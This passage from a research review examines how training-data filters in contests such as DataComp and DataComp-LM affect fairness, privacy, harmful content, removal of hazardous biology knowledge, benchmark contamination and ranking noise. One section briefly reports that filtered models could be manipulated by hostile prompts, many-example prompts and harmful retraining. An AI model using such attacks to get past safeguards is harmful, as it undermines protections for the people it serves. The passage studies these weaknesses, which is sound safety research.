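Like the filters discussed so far, deduplication doesn't select images by who appears in them, but it can still change how well a model works for different people. SemDeDup, a popular method, groups images with similar content and keeps one from each set of near-matches, so it removes many photos that are not exact copies.

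Slyman, Lee and colleagues (*FairDeDup*, 2024) used it to halve LAION-400M, a public set of image-caption pairs, and trained a CLIP model on the result. They tested the model on FACET, a set of photos of people in 52 occupations and other roles. For each role, they measured the gap in how often the model recognised different groups, such as male and female doctors.

They also developed a fairer version, FairDeDup. It starts with a list of 110 descriptions that combine age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity. When choosing among near-matches, it keeps the image closest to the description least represented so far in that part of the dataset.

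| Measure | Full dataset | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, right answer among top five | 89.9% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Gender gap, average role | 10.4 points | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, worst role | 30.3 points | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Skin-tone gap, average role | 10.0 points | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin-tone gap, worst role | 35.4 points | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Gap between middle-aged and younger people, average role | 6.3 points | 5.9 | 7.5 |

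Removing half of the data widened gender gaps and had mixed effects on skin tone and age, even though the ImageNet results alone would suggest that half was redundant. FairDeDup reduced most of the gaps, but it widened the average gap between middle-aged and younger people. It caused almost no loss in standard scores, which suggests that an entrant could often protect diversity of people without losing rank.

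Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the team trained only one model per dataset. The models trained on half the data also had half as much training, whereas a contest would have kept the amount of training fixed.

LAION-400M has no group labels, so it is unclear how much deduplication changed its mix of people. When Slyman and colleagues deduplicated the labelled FACET photos, the share of people not labelled as masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, or to 32.3% with FairDeDup. If the change in LAION-400M was similarly small, someone auditing only the data might have dismissed it.

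### Central and peripheral websites

Diversity of sources has the best record on a leaderboard so far. Badoni, Chen and Wang tested it in *Hubs or Fringes* (2026), using the DataComp-LM framework and Common Crawl's map of links between 13.9 million websites. They scored each site by how often it lies on the shortest chain of links between two others. By this measure, Facebook and Wikipedia are highly central, while a small dance-film company's site is peripheral.

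One experiment compared ways of selecting training data by training 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens and averaging their accuracy over 23 tasks. Randomly selected documents gave 39.8%, and taking half of the data from the most central sites and half from the most peripheral ones gave 41.4%. DataComp-LM's quality classifier alone gave 42.3%, and combining it with the central-peripheral mixture gave 43.8%.

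Models learned more facts from peripheral sites. Training on these sites alone raised the average score for science and factual knowledge from 34.2% to 35.4%, while training on central sites lowered it to 33.9%. Badoni and colleagues also conclude that central sites are better for symbolic reasoning, which includes following algorithms. That conclusion is much less certain, because models scored 19.9% when trained on central sites and 19.8% when trained on peripheral ones, compared with 19.0% for random documents. A second measure of centrality also gave nearly equal scores, 20.4% and 20.2%.

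The team compared many mixtures and reported the best results on the same 23 tasks, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. With a model of 412 million parameters, the best mixture without the quality classifier gained only 0.1 points. Even so, the experiment shows that including obscure websites can raise a score on a text leaderboard. It doesn't show that minorities benefit, because the team didn't check who writes those sites or whether the models understand those writers better.

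### Text filters, languages and cultures

Recent experiments on text mostly concern languages. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the best tenth of the documents in each language, but this may be too strict. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports better results on most benchmarks in French and Spanish from keeping 15%. The gains were especially clear on Include, a knowledge test, which suggests that the stricter filter discarded useful material. The best share to keep also differed between languages, so a threshold tuned on English may not suit others.

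*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) also reports that filtering data led to improvements in several languages. A model trained on English, Chinese, French and German, with equal training time for each, did about as well as models trained on English and one of the others. However, each language again had a guaranteed share of the training, unlike in DataComp-LM's English-only baseline.

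There is much less evidence on dialects. Deas and colleagues ran their 16 filters on African American Language from conversations, song lyrics, social media and web pages, but did not train any models on the filtered text. It is therefore still unknown whether a model trained on DataComp-LM's baseline dataset is worse at interpreting the dialect.

The choice of text can even affect how a model interprets pictures. Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *See It from My Perspective*, built vision-language models by connecting the same image encoder to two different language models. One was Llama 2, trained mostly on English, and the other was Baichuan 2, trained on English and Chinese. Both had 7 billion parameters and had seen about 2 trillion tokens. The tests asked the models to name household objects, answer questions about photos and identify the emotions that paintings evoke.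 For each task, the team measured bias as

Western bias = accuracy on the Western part / accuracy on the East Asian part

A value of 1 means equal accuracy, and a value of 2 means the model is right twice as often on the Western part. The models built on Baichuan 2 were less biased than those built on Llama 2, even when the questions were in English. Adding Chinese text only at the stage that connects images with language did not make up for its absence earlier. If this holds more generally, an English-only text filter could make a later model worse at understanding images from other cultures, and no text benchmark would reveal this. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 come from different companies and differ in more than their mix of languages.

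## Evidence on safety and harmful content

A dataset can be unsafe in several ways. It may contain pornography or a scan of someone's passport. A model trained on it may behave badly, for example by insulting people, or it may learn how to do something dangerous. A filter that reduces one problem can leave another untouched or make it worse, so the effect of ranking filters by benchmark scores has to be judged separately for each problem.

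### Explicit captions in DataComp's pool

Gadre and colleagues screened the pool before the contest, so entrants could not select the worst of the raw data. They ran every caption through Detoxify, a model that scores text from 0 to 1 for threats, insults, sexual content and similar categories, and dropped the image-caption pair if any score was above 0.1. They checked the images with a second classifier, which was fairly strict. It flagged 14.4% of a sample of 40,000 images, while Google's commercial detector flagged 3.5%.

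The text screen was harder to tune. Some explicit captions got through, and Detoxify handled innuendo, acronyms and multilingual text poorly. A threshold of 0.01 would have caught more but also flagged 35% of captions as insults, compared with 1.4% at 0.1.

In their audit of CLIP score filtering, Hong and colleagues also looked for harmful material that the screening had missed. They checked the source websites of about 400,000 image-text pairs using categories from the internet company Cloudflare. About 1% (4,104 pairs) came from sites in categories such as pornography, extremism and violence. The team read the captions of these pairs and found 211 that were sexually explicit, but did not look at the images.

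Only 11 of the 211 explicit captions (5%) passed the CLIP filter, compared with 30% of the whole pool, so a filter chosen for its effect on accuracy also removed most of the explicit captions. Exposure falls slightly less than the pass rate suggests, because training on the top 30% uses each pair about 3.3 times. Explicit captions are therefore used about 37 times in total instead of 211, a reduction of more than 80%.

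Pairs from the flagged sites passed at 25%, close to the overall rate. An explicit image with a bland but accurate caption could therefore pass easily.

Hong and colleagues estimate that between 250,000 and 450,000 explicit captions in the full pool would pass the filter. This range is too narrow for an estimate based on a count of 11, since sampling error alone gives a range of about 180,000 to 630,000. The true number is probably higher, because they counted only English captions from sites that Cloudflare had flagged.

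Even a small amount of remaining harmful content can be serious. Five of the explicit captions contained words like "teen" and "schoolgirl". LAION-5B, an older dataset that overlaps with DataComp's pool, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, some of which LAION's image classifier had missed. DataComp uses a modified version of that classifier, retrained on the same data. Hong and colleagues conclude that nobody can assume DataComp's pool is free of such material.

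### Private documents and unblurred faces

A later audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), searched the smallest pool, a random thousandth of the full one, for personal information. It found credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and birth certificates. Some of the material concerned children, including a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with a caption that gave the child's full name and medical condition.

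The team made a careful count of résumés and cover letters:

1. They used software to read the text in every image and searched it for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae". This gave 3,634 images that they could still download.
2. They removed everything that was illegible, obviously fake or not a résumé or cover letter, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online and kept only documents that shared at least three details with a public profile or news article. This left 168.

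For the full pool, this implies between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some listed disabilities, race or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Any applicants who posted their résumés willingly did so to find work. Many of the documents were on image-hosting sites, where someone else may have uploaded them.

DataComp's download tool blurs the faces it detects, but it misses some. Hong and colleagues compared its face detector with Amazon's on 100,000 images. Amazon's detector found faces in 1,445 images where DataComp's found none. The team checked these by eye and confirmed human faces in 854, which implies at least 100 million images with unblurred faces in the full pool. Most of these faces are tiny and would be hard to recognise, though the team also found many clear ones. Users can also turn off the blurring, and the list of face positions the tool uses would help anyone who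 wanted to extract the faces.

In two comparisons by Gadre and colleagues, blurring lowered the leaderboard score by 0.003, as much as the ByteDance team gained from its digit images. A difference that small could be due to chance, but if the contest made blurring optional, entrants would still have a slight incentive to skip it.

The privacy audit covers the unfiltered pool, so it doesn't show how many private documents pass the winning filter. The number could be low, because few scanned documents resemble ImageNet photos. But OpenAI's CLIP models can recognize text in images, so a résumé might get a high CLIP score if its caption repeats the applicant's name and job title. The pool includes a CLIP score for every image-text pair, so researchers could look up the 168 documents' scores without training a model.

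Removing a document from the web only partly solves the problem. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the smallest pool no longer worked, but the captions were still in the published list. By then, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times. The organisers intended the pool for academic research, but its licence doesn't forbid commercial use.

### Faces labelled as criminals

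Harmful material in the training data may or may not affect how the model behaves. Gadre and colleagues tested one kind of harmful behaviour by repeating an experiment OpenAI had run on its original CLIP models. They gave the model a photo of a face and a list of labels that included combinations of race and gender, such as "black woman" and "indian man", as well as "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". They then counted how often the model chose a crime-related label.

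They ran the test on their best model from each track. The Bring Your Own Data model had trained on pairs from the pool with high CLIP scores plus four outside datasets. These are the results for the photos in FairFace:

| Labelled race of the person | Crime-related label, filtering track | Crime-related label, Bring Your Own Data |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.3% | 16.8% |
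| Indian | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 8.6% | 30.9% |

The filtering-track model chose a crime-related label for white faces more than five times as often as for Black faces, the opposite of what many people would expect from a model trained on web data. The pattern was similar but weaker on UTKFace, the other set of face photos (16.1% for white faces against 6.8% for Black faces).

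The design of the test may explain part of this. The model picks a crime-related label only if no combination of race and gender fits better. People rarely write "white man" under a photo, so that label may be a weak match even for a white man's face, and the model may pick "suspicious person" instead. If so, the low figure for Black faces mainly reflects how readily the model uses the label "black", and is not evidence that the model is free of prejudice.

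The Bring Your Own Data model assigned crime-related labels more often for five of the seven groups. It was also worse at distinguishing white from non-white faces in FairFace (76.5% against 86.4%), which fits the same explanation. But on UTKFace the two models did this almost equally well, and the Bring Your Own Data model still assigned crime-related labels more often for four of the five groups. Another possible cause is that the outside datasets contained unblurred faces, which gave the model more opportunity to associate faces with words.

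In this comparison, the model trained on the dataset with the higher leaderboard score (0.663 against 0.649) produced fewer crime-related labels for most groups. This is weak evidence that ranking by accuracy favours safety, because there are only two models and they differ in several ways. It is also unclear whether filtering made the problem better or worse, because Gadre and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on the unfiltered pool. They had already trained one at the same scale, so adding this comparison would take little extra work.

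For both models, the share of faces labelled with non-human terms such as "animal" or "gorilla" was at most 0.2% in every group.

### Toxic text and the model's behaviour

Evidence of a conflict between scores and safety is more direct for language models. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) compared models trained on differently filtered versions of the same text. Filtering for quality improved results on standard tasks but made the models produce more toxic text. Filtering out toxic text had the opposite effects. A contest that ranks entries by their scores on standard tasks would therefore reward the first filter and penalise the second.

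DataComp-LM's results can't show whether its winning quality classifier has the same side effect, because the organisers didn't specifically test for safety.

Removing toxic text and accepting a slightly lower benchmark score doesn't always produce a safer model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) discusses two papers from the same year, by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues. Both teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from the training data, trained models on the rest, and then gave the models safety training. These models were sometimes easier to manipulate with hostile prompts than models that had seen the harmful text before the same safety training.

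Both teams suggest that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. A person who doesn't know that a word is a slur, for example, may repeat it. On this view, including some toxic data in training can make a model easier to correct later, and a leaderboard that gave points for clean data could favour filters that make correction harder.

The evidence for this is mixed, because the filtered models did worse only sometimes and only against certain attacks. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on the models from Maini and colleagues. They found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones, and that prompts containing many examples could defeat them. This suggests that removing toxic text is an unreliable safeguard, but it does not show that toxic text is good for models.

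A toxicity test run before developers train a model to be polite is a poor guide to how toxic the finished model will be. DataComp-LM scores models before any such training, so even with a toxicity test, its leaderboard could favour a dataset that turns out worse after that training.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues had much more success removing facts. They suspect this is because a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise information, whereas a technical fact appears in only a few documents. If those documents are missing, the model can't learn the fact.

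They tested this on biology that could be relevant to weapons, using DataComp-LM's dataset for 500 billion of their 550 billion training tokens. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters. The filter had three steps:

1. A language model read papers on the hazardous topics and listed their technical terms.
2. A simple search flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms. This was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.
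3. The strict version deleted all flagged documents. The milder version had a classifier check them and kept those that it judged harmless.

The most complicated version of this method added less than 1% to the cost of training. The team measured the effect with questions from WMDP-Bio, which tests knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Guessing scores about 25% on both hazardous-biology tests in the table. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

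| Test | No filter | Strict | Strict, then milder for the final phase | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% | 35.3% |
| Hazardous biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% | 43.9% |
| PIQA | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 78.4% |
| LAMBADA | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% | 51.8% |
| HellaSwag | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% | 55.4% |
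| Average of the last four | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 57.4% |

The strict filter lowered the average on ordinary tests by only about half a point. Part of its loss on MMLU may be intended, because MMLU includes questions on virology and other biology. The other two filters raised the average, but most of that gain came from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test. There was only one model for each filter, which is not enough to conclude that removing hazardous text makes a model better at predicting words.

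PIQA and HellaSwag both count towards DataComp-LM's CORE score, and neither changed by more than two points. An entrant could therefore probably remove this material without falling far in the ranking. The ranking would not reward the work either, and DataComp-LM's own filter evidently did not do it. A classifier that favours clear explanations will presumably give a high score to a clear explanation of how a virus mutates. (The last 50 billion training tokens included extra specialist text, so the unfiltered model did not learn all of its hazardous biology from DataComp-LM's data.)

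Removing the documents also gave lasting protection, which matters for models that anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could resist. They could still use hazardous information if someone put it in the prompt. Combining the filter with a safeguard added after training reduced this problem, but no combination withstood an attack that used both retraining and prompts.

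A contest could add WMDP-Bio to its tests and reward low scores, but it would need to guard against guessing strategies. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the original version, which is higher than the unfiltered model's score in the table. O'Brien and colleagues addressed this by dropping questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also warn that their filters may have affected the models in ways that standard benchmarks don't detect.

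### When a leaderboard counts a dangerous skill

CORE does not test hazardous biology, so removing text about it from the training data barely lowers an entrant's score. Entrants have less incentive to remove data that teaches a dangerous skill when the leaderboard tests that skill.

Suppose a leaderboard averages 22 equally weighted tests, one of which measures skill at hacking. Two entries are identical except that one leaves out material on cyberattacks to limit misuse, and this lowers its score on the hacking test from 90% to 80%. If the other 21 scores are the same, the safer entry's average is lower by

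(90 − 80) / 22 ≈ 0.45 points

The safer entry would have to score about 0.48 points higher on each of the other 21 tests to tie. A smaller gap can decide a close contest. If the organisers dropped the hacking test, the two entries would tie, and if they subtracted its score instead of adding it, the safer entry would win by 0.45 points. The data are the same in all three cases, so the ranking depends entirely on whether the organisers treat hacking skill as good, neutral or bad.

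A contest for coding data might reasonably treat a test of finding security weaknesses as a measure of useful skill, since people who defend computer systems need to find those weaknesses before attackers do. Leaving out material about attacks may also protect less than leaving out dangerous material does in biology, because a strong model can perhaps work out many attacks from a general knowledge of programming, but it can't work out the results of a virology experiment it has never read about. If so, filtering would protect least against skills that build on the ordinary abilities that leaderboards reward.

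## Experiments on whether filters favour text that resembles the tests

A leaderboard score can also mislead people about the skills it does measure. A filter may raise a model's exam results by selecting text that teaches the subject better, or by selecting text that resembles the exam questions or copies them outright. There is reason to suspect the latter of DataComp-LM's quality classifier, because its examples of good text were mostly questions and instructions with helpful answers.

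### Test questions hidden among web pages

Godey and colleagues, who built the French-English Gaperon models, tested how quality classifiers treat benchmark questions:

1. They took 15 questions from MMLU (three each from anatomy, computer security, geography, moral scenarios and physics), ten from GSM8K, a test of school maths, and ten from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.
2. They turned each question into a separate document with the question, the answer choices and the solution.
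3. They mixed these 35 documents with 99,965 ordinary ones from FineWeb.
4. They scored all 100,000 documents with four quality classifiers and checked where the 35 ranked.

DataComp-LM's classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank them high, perhaps because its developers had asked for text that would be useful for teaching in schools. The team's own classifier, which selects for accurate, clear and useful writing in general, did not favour them much.

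This matters if some test questions have leaked onto the web. Suppose a pool of one million documents contains ten leaked questions, or one in 100,000. A filter that keeps the top 5% leaves 50,000 documents. If all ten questions are among them, they now make up one document in 5,000, which is 20 times their original share. In general,

increase in share = pass rate of leaked questions / pass rate of all documents

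and here that is 1 / 0.05 = 20. The filter adds no new copies, but a model that trains on a fixed number of tokens will see each leaked question about 20 times as often. DataComp-LM's team kept the top tenth, so their classifier can raise the share at most tenfold.

The experiment is small, and its MMLU questions cover only five of the 57 subjects. Real leaked questions also appear on web pages with menus and advertisements, which might lower the scores the classifiers give them. The team had an interest in the result, since one of the four classifiers was its own.

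### Leaked questions in real training data

Godey and colleagues estimated how many questions have leaked by searching the training data of OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two generations of open language models. They found the exact wording of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo-2's data, compared with 1% in OLMo-1's. OLMo-2's developers had used DataComp-LM's dataset, which includes an educational website containing much of MMLU's electrical engineering section, with answers and explanations.

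The 24% figure is rough. The search looked for the question but not the answer, so a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" will match many unrelated pages. It also missed copies with different formatting. The two training sets differ in more than their filters, so the classifier may be responsible for only part of the increase.

OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions the search had found than on the rest. If leaks caused that whole gap, they added about

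0.24 × 6.2 ≈ 1.5 points

to its MMLU score. The true effect is probably smaller, because one of the Gaperon models also had a gap of 6.2 points and Llama 3.1 8B had one of 8.4. Questions that appear on many websites may simply be easier. Then again, these other models may have seen leaked copies too, so they are not a clean comparison.

HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, provides slightly more specific evidence. Many of its questions come from the how-to site WikiHow, and the team found exact matches for 19% of these, including the correct ending, in OLMo-2's data. The smallest OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on the matched questions than on WikiHow questions overall. For the other models, the difference was between 0.5 and 2.6 points. Leaks may therefore have raised OLMo-2's score by two to four points on the matched questions, which would raise its score on all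 the WikiHow questions by less than one point.

### Does a leak survive a long training run?

Inserting test questions into the training data gives a more direct answer than searching for them. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues inserted questions from seven benchmarks and compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on unseen ones.

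The effect was large in short training runs. A model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, scored 15 points higher on questions it had seen four times. But when a smaller model was trained on 15 times as many tokens per parameter, even 12 repetitions made no clear difference. The team also added questions late in the training of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about two points.

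*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same kind of forgetting, although questions repeated 144 times still had a detectable effect at the end of training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied competition maths problems that require a written solution. Up to ten copies of the test barely raised their small models' scores, while around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain disappeared entirely when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised the solutions without getting better at maths.

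*The Contamination Paradox* offers a possible explanation for why some effects are large and others negligible. How much a model memorises depends on its size and on the share of leaked questions in its training data. Longer training on fresh text lowers that share, while a filter that favours exam questions raises it.

This makes the finding about long runs less reassuring for data contests. One of DataComp-LM's standard settings trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, and Bordt and colleagues found large effects at that ratio. The text they added for longer runs also contained none of the planted questions. In a longer run on filtered web data, the added text would probably contain more copies of test questions, so their share of the training data might hardly fall.

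### Reworded copies

Developers can delete test questions from training data, but the usual methods search only for matching strings of words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training examples that set the same task as a test question in different words. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data for Olmo 3, a newer model in the same family. Every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems they checked from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard cleaning method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

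The team then fine-tuned models on reworded questions from MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. These duplicates made up four in every 10,000 training examples, the team's estimate of how common they are in practice. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicates in the training data. In most of the team's experiments, scores on related benchmarks did not improve. So a model can get better at one test without memorising its questions or becoming more capable in general.

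These results may overstate the problem. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows only how such a rate of duplication could affect MuSR scores. The training examples also included worked reasoning from a stronger model, which may have taught the models something useful. And the models were close to guessing on the related test used for MuSR, so that test might have missed a real improvement.

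One result counts against the idea that any resemblance to a test raises scores. When the team fine-tuned on the non-duplicate texts most similar to MuSR questions, accuracy barely changed. This may not hold for filters, however, because fine-tuning is brief and a filter affects all of pretraining.

### What a classifier selects as it gets stricter

*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (Gao, 2021) was an early warning about quality classifiers. Gao copied the method behind GPT-3's filter, using a classifier that distinguished popular web pages (OpenWebText2) from ordinary ones. Six versions of the filter discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. For each version, Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 40 GB of the filtered text and tested it on 13 tasks.

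Average accuracy rose, then fell as the filter got stricter. All the models trained on the same amount of text, so a shortage of data can't explain the decline. Gao suspected Goodhart's law and checked what the filter was discarding. The share of book-like text stayed about level until the filter removed some 60% of documents, then dropped steeply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. A filter that selected for good writing in general should have kept more of both.

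Several of the 13 tasks gave no clear trend, and Gao tested only one classifier. DataComp-LM's filter is also very strict, but it raises scores. The choice of "good" examples may explain the difference, because DataComp-LM used answers to questions, which are connected to the tests in a way that Gao's popular web pages are not.

The experiments in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* support this explanation. The researchers trained classifiers on five sets of "high-quality" text, used each to filter web data, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a school science test. If the filters worked by finding text like the high-quality set, the models should also have become better at predicting that set. With four of the five sets, predictions improved only up to a point as filtering became stricter, then got worse.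 For two of these, the strictest filters led to worse predictions than no filter. With the fifth set, which consisted of ARC-Easy questions, accuracy and prediction improved together.

The reason lies in how a classifier scores a document. An ideal classifier's score is

score = p(good) / (p(good) + p(web))

where p(good) is how likely the document is to occur in the high-quality set and p(web) is how likely it is to occur in ordinary web data. Suppose document A has a likelihood of 4 in both, and document B has 1 in the high-quality set and 0.1 on the web. A is four times as typical of good text, but it scores 4/8 = 0.50 and B scores 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. The classifier therefore prefers text that is unusual for the web, even if it is also somewhat unusual for the high-quality set.

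This helps on tests. The researchers divided one high-quality set into tenths by classifier score and found that the top tenth was the most similar to ARC-Easy. In another experiment, they built a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on it scored 50.1%, compared with 53.8% for a model trained on web text chosen by a classifier that used the set as its good examples.

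Their title suggests a favourable reading, that the filter mainly removes noise, but they also conclude that this kind of filtering "should only be seen as a way to better align with downstream evaluations". Both could be true, since a filter that favours text resembling the tests would also remove spam. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the discarded text is worthless. In its small-scale experiments, sufficiently large models with enough training predicted even educational text better after learning from unfiltered web data than from any of five filtered versions, including DataComp-LM's.

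### Practice at the kind of task

A model can also do better on a test because it has had more practice at that kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters across 56 language models. They fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is training compute, c is the point where models begin to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal training compute. The lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

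The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead became small and statistically insignificant. This suggests that the newer models had led mostly because they had already been trained on more material of this kind. Some of their developers had added instruction data to pretraining, and others had chosen their data by benchmark results, as entrants in a data contest do.

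Leaked questions are a less likely cause of that lead, because memorised answers should help whether or not the model chooses among lettered options. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, which has no lettered options. An advantage appeared when the team presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, a paper from Apple, reports a result that supports the same conclusion. The researchers selected web documents for their similarity to various kinds of text and trained a model on each selection. Unfiltered data gave an average of 56.0% on ten standard tests, and selecting for similarity to Wikipedia gave 55.9%. Similarity to DM Mathematics, a collection of computer-generated school maths exercises, gave 60.4%, slightly more than similarity to DataComp-LM's own examples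 of good text (60.2%). Hardly any of the ten tests involve calculation, so the exercises' question-and-answer style may have mattered more than the maths. But style can't be the whole explanation, because similarity to Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, gave only 56.3%.

### Gains on tests that nobody tuned for

Gains that persist on held-out benchmarks suggest that a filter does more than prepare models for particular tests. The best evidence of such gains is from *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), by DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation and so profits if it works. The company trained two models with 2 billion parameters each, one on a public collection of images with text and the other on its own curated version of that collection. It kept everything else the same and removed test material from both datasets.

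| Tests | Uncurated data | Curated data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 used in tuning the curation | 55.1% | 70.5% | +15.4 |
| Seven of these, without the four on locating objects | 68.8% | 73.6% | +4.8 |
| Nine held-out | 52.2% | 59.4% | +7.2 |

Scores rose on all nine held-out tests, including BLINK, which asks questions about several images at once, although the training data had only single images. The gain on held-out tests is less than half the gain on the tests used in tuning. However, the tuning tests include four on locating objects in a picture, where scores rose by an average of about 34 points, and the gain on the other tuning tests is smaller than the held-out gain.

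These nine tests are "held-out" only in the sense that nobody used them to design the curation. Some of them test the same skills as the other 11. The company also added newly generated training data, so the result doesn't show the effect of filtering alone.

The Gaperon project is a partial counterexample. Its classifier did not favour exam questions, and the models trained on the data it selected had disappointing benchmark scores. But when another language model judged samples of their writing, the version trained mostly on this data tended to do better than comparable models in French and English. The benchmarks apparently did not measure this strength, though automatic judges also have biases.

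### How much of a gain each explanation can cover

The Apple team's results allow a rough division because they include unfiltered data and filters with different targets. The table splits the ten standard tests from the team's longest training runs into two groups. Four are exam-style tests of school or academic knowledge (MMLU, SciQ and the two halves of ARC), and the other six cover common sense, passage completion and factual questions.

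| Filter | Four exam-style tests | Six other tests | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after basic cleaning | 68.7% | 59.7% | 63.3% |
| DataComp-LM's classifier | 72.8% | 59.5% | 64.8% |
| Aimed at 39 different tests | 72.9% | 59.7% | 65.0% |
| Aimed at these ten tests | 73.9% | 61.7% | 66.5% |

Exact copies of test questions explain very little of these gains. The team had deleted text that overlapped with the test questions, and in shorter training runs this changed the average by only 0.2 points, compared with the filter's total gain of about six points. Reworded copies may have survived the deletion, and nobody has measured their effect here. But even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to any benchmark question, so most of them can't have been copies.

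The choice of target tests explains more of the improvement. In the long runs, filtering aimed at the ten tests used for scoring gained 3.2 points over no filter, while filtering aimed at 39 different tests gained 1.7. About half of the improvement therefore depended on knowing which tests would count, compared with only about a fifth in the shorter runs.

The rest of the gain carries over to tests that the filter did not target, but it is still narrow. DataComp-LM's classifier added four points on the exam-style tests and nothing on the other six. Data that was better in general should have helped at least a little on both groups. MMLU rose by 8.5 points, close to the 7-point lead that disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all models the same practice. Practice could therefore account for most of the MMLU gain. It is a less convincing explanation for the gains of three to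 four points on the two halves of ARC, which researchers usually score without lettered options, so the classifier probably also selects text that teaches some science.

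## Experiments on whether a ranking holds at other scales

A filter can improve the model used in a contest and still be the wrong choice for a larger one. Most entrants can't afford to train large models, so they compare filters using small models and short training runs, then recommend the winner for large ones. DataComp's largest training run uses about 10,000 times as much GPU time as its smallest. Choosing a filter from small runs works only if those runs rank the filters accurately and the ranking stays the same as models and training runs get larger.

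### Identical data, different scores

Yu and colleagues at ByteDance found that their leaderboard scores varied between runs on the same data, even with a fixed random seed, which should have removed most of the randomness from training. They attribute part of the variation to tasks on which every model scores close to chance, and name Rendered SST2 and two tasks about counting objects and judging distances in computer-generated scenes.

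Such tasks can matter a lot in a plain average. Suppose accuracy on each of five near-random tasks varies independently between runs, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The leaderboard score would then have a standard deviation of

√5 × 0.05 / 38 ≈ 0.003

from these tasks alone. That is about as much as the team measured in total (0.003 to 0.004), and these tasks reveal almost nothing about the data.

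The team's ten-run averages show how large a lead must be to be distinguished from noise. The last two columns below are calculated from the team's figures, assuming that the measured averages are the true averages and that the noise is normally distributed.

| Step added | Gain in leaderboard score | Chance that one run each gives the wrong order | Chance with ten runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored CLIP score | 0.048 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
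| Likeness to 22 tasks | 0.030 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Repeating the best pairs | 0.001 | 41% | 23% |
| Removing similar images | 0.006 | 10% | under 0.1% |
| Adding digit images | 0.003 | 28% | 3% |

As a rule of thumb, a lead at this scale should be at least about 0.01 to be distinguished from noise if each filter had one run, or 0.003 if each had ten. Single runs are good enough to find big improvements but not to refine them. Luck also inflates the top score. Among ten equally good entries with one run each, the highest would on average be about 0.005 above the group's mean.

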